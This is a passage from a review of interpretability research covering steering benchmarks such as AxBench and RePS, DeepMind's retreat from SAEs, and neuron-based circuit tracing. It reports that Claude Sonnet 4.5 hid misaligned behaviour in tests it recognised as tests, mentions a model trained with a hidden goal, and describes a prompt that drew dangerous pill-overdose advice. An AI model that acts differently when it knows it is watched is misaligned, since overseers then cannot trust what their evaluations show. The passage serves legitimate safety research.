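The weight β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the concept answer than to the ordinary one. Training then removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the opposite preference. If the direction is (1, 0), removing it turns the activation (4, 4) into (0, 4). An earlier method of this kind kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops that restriction because an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is bound to be unlikely under the original model.

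| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector trained with RePS | Vector with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 |

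RePS beat prompting in one setting. In the other settings where both RePS and ReFT-r1 have scores, RePS came closer to prompting than ReFT-r1 did. The two largest models gave longer answers and were tested on only 100 concepts, so their scores aren't comparable with the rest. On these two models, RePS barely improved on standard training.

Given the last column, a low score in the original *AxBench* ranking may reflect poor tuning. *AxBench* ranked a steering vector with standard training last, with a score of 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model. The same kind of vector now scored 0.788 there. The RePS team varied the steering strength at random during training and searched widely for good settings, which probably explains most of the change. Poor tuning is a less plausible explanation for DiffMean's low score, because DiffMean has no training to tune.

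Steering can also suppress a concept. In ordinary use, prompting suppressed concepts better than RePS, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27-billion-parameter model. But RePS suppression was harder than prompting for users to get around with adversarial prompts.

Another practical advantage of a prompt is that it can name any concept without new training. *HyperSteer* (2025) addresses this with a network that turns a description of a concept into a steering vector. On concepts from its training data, it outperformed ReFT-r1 and came close to prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also tests its steering network on concepts that were not in the training data. That network has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, so the method loses much of the simplicity of adding one direction.

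*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) almost exactly reproduced the original prompting score on the 9-billion-parameter model, obtaining 1.079 with its own steering prompts. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported that a small trained component called a shift adapter steered nearly as well as LoRA on 500 *AxBench* concepts with the 2-billion-parameter model. The paper chose the training settings for each concept using only the other 499.

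*AxBench* is more lenient, since it tunes the steering strength on the concept under test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests whether a method stays reliable at one fixed setting, which it argues earlier steering benchmarks don't check. It also tests whether the model keeps its other abilities and whether steering still works under harder conditions.

### Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs

The doubts about SAEs extended beyond steering. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers on one set of requests and tested them on other datasets, with new tricks for disguising harmful requests and for making harmless ones look harmful.

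An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and although about 20 features could, they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

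The experiment assumes that a classifier built from a few clean concepts generalises better, an assumption the team later became less confident in. If it is wrong, even a perfect SAE could have lost to the probe. The SAEs did help the team find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do this kind of checking about as well.

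Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority because of the combined evidence, including the *AxBench* steering results. They said their own experiment would not have been enough on its own. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling model behaviour.

Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the standard measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

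One reason is that the pressure to use few features can distort them. Every pig is a mammal, but an SAE can activate one feature for a pig instead of two if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". The resulting "mammal" feature misses some mammals, and a user couldn't guess why. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse on the standard measures but was much better at separating concepts.

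In December 2025, the DeepMind team described a broader change in its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and now measures progress on proxy tasks, testable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. It recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and develop new ones only when those fail. Arora applies a similar standard, though the team justifies its own by the need to make advanced AI safe.

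Its main example is a case where steering was useful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. *AxBench* could not have revealed this use for steering, because its tasks can be stated plainly in a prompt.

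The DeepMind team still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team advises them to build a dataset for it.

### Benchmarks in a young field

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, question whether researchers in the field should judge their work by benchmarks yet. As Potts summarises their case in *Methodological disaster zone*, researchers are still working out their goals, so they need room to explore without fixed metrics or settled rules about what counts as a result. A benchmark can keep people refining old ideas when they should be trying new ones.

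Potts shares the worry but thinks that having no benchmarks is riskier. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program has remained a "program" for more than 30 years. Without a common test, he argues, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while outsiders must keep defending their assumptions. A good benchmark score gets people to consider an unfashionable idea. He says his group built AxBench in a few months on a "shoestring budget", and that Anthropic could afford to build a new benchmark every week and replace each one as ideas changed.

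The history of AxBench mostly supports Potts. The original paper badly underrated trained steering vectors, and a shared test made the error easy to see and correct. The test also let defenders of SAEs respond with results that others could check. But Olah and Jermyn's concern applies too, because much of the later work has tried to raise scores for concepts that someone has already named, where SAEs are least useful.

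Discovery is harder to score, but it can be done. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

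## Comparing learned features with a model's own neurons

Besides steering with SAE features, researchers use them as the parts of a circuit, a small set of connected model components that accounts for a behaviour. But a model already has parts of its own, including the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. The MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. A final step, the down-projection, mixes these activations into a shorter list that the rest of the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer.

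Researchers turned away from neurons because many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. SAEs are meant to separate these concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

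Transcoders are a variant of SAEs designed for tracing circuits. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few of its many features at a time. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this line of work left out a baseline. Anthropic's team had tried keeping only the most active neurons, but had not reported running its own tracing method on neurons. Other researchers had treated the MLP's outputs as neurons, although the down-projection has already mixed the actual neurons by that point. Neurons also have practical advantages over learned features, which have to be trained for each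 model and reproduce it imperfectly, leaving an unexplained error in every circuit.

### Scoring a circuit

The main test is subject-verb agreement, which was also among CausalGym's tasks. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average value over a dataset and measure how much of the logit difference remains:

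faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.4 with every unit set to its average, and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.83.

Completeness reverses the test by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. If that leaves a logit difference of 0.7, completeness is (0.7 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.08. Despite the name, 0 is the best score, because it means nothing outside the circuit can perform the task. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if the model has a second mechanism for the same task.

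### Two hundred neurons for agreement

The test used four sentence patterns, some of which put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, Arora and colleagues found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested it on 40 held-out pairs. An attribution method estimates each unit's effect on the logit difference, and the units with the highest estimated effects form the circuit.

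Circuits built from the neurons before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. This is probably because each neuron has its own nonlinear step, which makes training more likely to give single neurons distinct roles. Each entry in the output is just a weighted sum of all the neurons.

The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method. The older one, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other. At each step it uses a backward pass, a calculation that starts from the output and finds how sensitive it is to each internal number. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Arora's team and another group developed it at the same time. It has four steps:

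1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and record the activations.
2. Treat the attention weights, the scaling factors and the curved part of each neuron's function as constants, fixed at their values for this sentence. The output stays the same, but what remains is almost entirely addition and multiplication by constants.
3. Do one backward pass from the logit difference, halving the sensitivity wherever the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.
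4. Multiply each neuron's sensitivity by the difference between its activations in the two sentences.

The halving prevents double counting. A Llama neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Its sensitivity to the first number is 3 and to the second is 2, so multiplying each number by its sensitivity credits each with 6, or 12 in total. Halving the sensitivities brings the total back to 6. Without the halving, credit would double at every MLP on the way back through the model.

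Circuits of about 200 neurons selected with RelP had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits of the same size made of SAE features. (A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.) Arora and colleagues scored the circuits on the unmodified model, so the simplifications in RelP affect only which neurons are selected.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns one grammatical task with templated sentences, and it relies on public SAEs rather than trying to train the best ones for the task. Neurons also came close to SAEs in two Gemma-2 models, where wider SAEs made little difference. But the agreement test didn't include transcoders, which may be stronger competitors. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested an SAE and a transcoder on a model whose true units are known by design, and the transcoder's features matched those units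 much more closely than the SAE's did.

A list of neurons also leaves out how they interact. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far more than anyone could read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to repeat an Anthropic case study of a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model may first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. Anthropic had used transcoders to find features for these steps in Claude.

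RelP traced 257 neurons for the question. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of what makes each neuron fire to pick 23 by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

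One "say a capital" neuron had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues varied its strength on 50 questions of this kind, and on most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, and it is stronger than the evidence from the six groups because it covers many questions.

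The groups of neurons depend more on human judgement. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, which leaves 234 others unexplained, and they chose a steering strength for each group. Some descriptions fit loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset at many positions. A reader would learn little about state capitals from these neurons, but the model may still need them to answer.

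Other case studies covered addition, antonyms in several languages and the model's representation of its user. In the addition study, Arora and colleagues found a neuron for each possible last digit of the answer whose attribution score helped distinguish sums ending in that digit from other sums. For a random pair of sums, one ending in that digit and one ending in another, the neuron's score was either higher for the first at least 90% of the time or lower at least 90% of the time.

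### Automating the descriptions

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove the manual work. Descriptions of a neuron usually come from the text around the token where it fires, but beyond the first three layers the preceding eight tokens often explain little of its activation. *ADAG* instead gives each neuron an attribution profile, which measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word.

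The system groups neurons that have similar profiles in both respects. A language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts the profile from each description alone. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Researchers still choose the number of groups.

On the groups that people had picked for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as an expert's for the inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for the outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of 20 attempts as judged by the scoring model. When run from start to finish, *ADAG* found a group labelled "capital city first token". Silencing this group changed the answer from Austin (96.5% probability) to Texas (93.4%).

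The more practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. A hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and the model may recommend taking all five. *ADAG* traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without steering, 28% of answers to the original prompt were harmful. Silencing 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21% and 13% respectively.

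Steering in the other direction had smaller effects. Doubling the "pills" group reduced harmful answers to 20%, and silencing the "ridiculous" group reduced them to 12%. The experiment identifies neurons that influence the outcome, but in the study that discovered the behavior, rewording the prompt had already moved the rate between 0% and 88.5%. By Arora's usual standard, *ADAG* would still have to show that its groups help fix the problem better than a simpler method would.

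Its grouping method already has a simple alternative. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model the descriptions of individual features and ask it to sort them into groups, which costs 3 to 6 cents for a small circuit. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, their method produced a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Those circuits came from transcoders in Gemma-2-2B, so we can't tell from this result which method is better, but Patel and colleagues also ran theirs on neurons. On arithmetic, their method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

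### Do the same neurons recur?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons each time it performs a task. Across six tasks and five models, they took the top 10% of neurons for each example as its circuit. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit, so a circuit traced on one example did not reliably show which neurons the model would use on another. Silencing these shared neurons damaged performance on their own task far more than on others. The neurons selected by RelP and by a version of integrated gradients for the same task overlapped by only 16%.

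This makes it risky to generalise from a single traced question, but it doesn't contradict the agreement result, which averaged scores over sentences built from the same template and needed far fewer neurons. Li and Subramani's preliminary tests suggest that circuits made of learned features have the same problem.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together. One group of six makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing the six usually changed the prediction substantially. Silencing all but four of the other 86,000 or so neurons in the same layers left it nearly intact. Those four rank among the most important neurons in their layers on more than 20% of all prompts, and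 three of them are among the 12 that Arora and colleagues had excluded from their circuits.

Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The search covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss mechanisms that span several positions, and the true share could be higher.

Two studies from November 2026 measured how many neurons a model needs at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP modules. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen modules raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9%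 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so larger models leave more neurons for a person to understand.

### What learned features add

In a brief, hedged remark in *Recruiting*, Arora says SAE features "seem to be the wrong choice" of primitives, or basic building blocks, for agents that do interpretability research, and he points to Anthropic's work on automated auditing. He doesn't reject SAEs altogether. In the neuron paper, he and his three co-authors ask for any new dictionary method (one that learns a set of features, such as an SAE or transcoder) to be compared with neurons. They also consider it "prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first" while the properties of the true features remain unknown.

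In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the models' own neurons. Many features were near-copies of single neurons. These copies were a minority of all features but accounted for about half or more of the feature activity in late layers. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also copies, which suggests that many of the others depend on chance.

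They also replaced an MLP with either its most active neurons or a transcoder. The neurons did worse at first, but with one small trained correction they preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, so some of that extra accuracy apparently has little effect on what the model writes.

Transcoders were much better than neurons at isolating specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature or neuron that best detected the phrase and checked what activated it most strongly. The phrase itself was the strongest activator in 75.6% of cases for transcoders, and almost never for neurons. Gemma represented "red" with three neurons that each had other uses, while transcoder features combined neurons into a clean "red". Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder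 features when they fired strongly, but harder to interpret over their full range. This may be part of why Templeton and colleagues found random neurons so confusing.

Another part may be that researchers looked mainly at what makes neurons fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Part 2* reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

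*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the main defence of SAEs, which is still that they are useful for discovery. Shilov and colleagues' search shows that neurons can support discovery too, but most of the groups it found were simple. A language model classified 42% of the groups as serving common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular words, and fewer than 4% as retrieving information or computing something.
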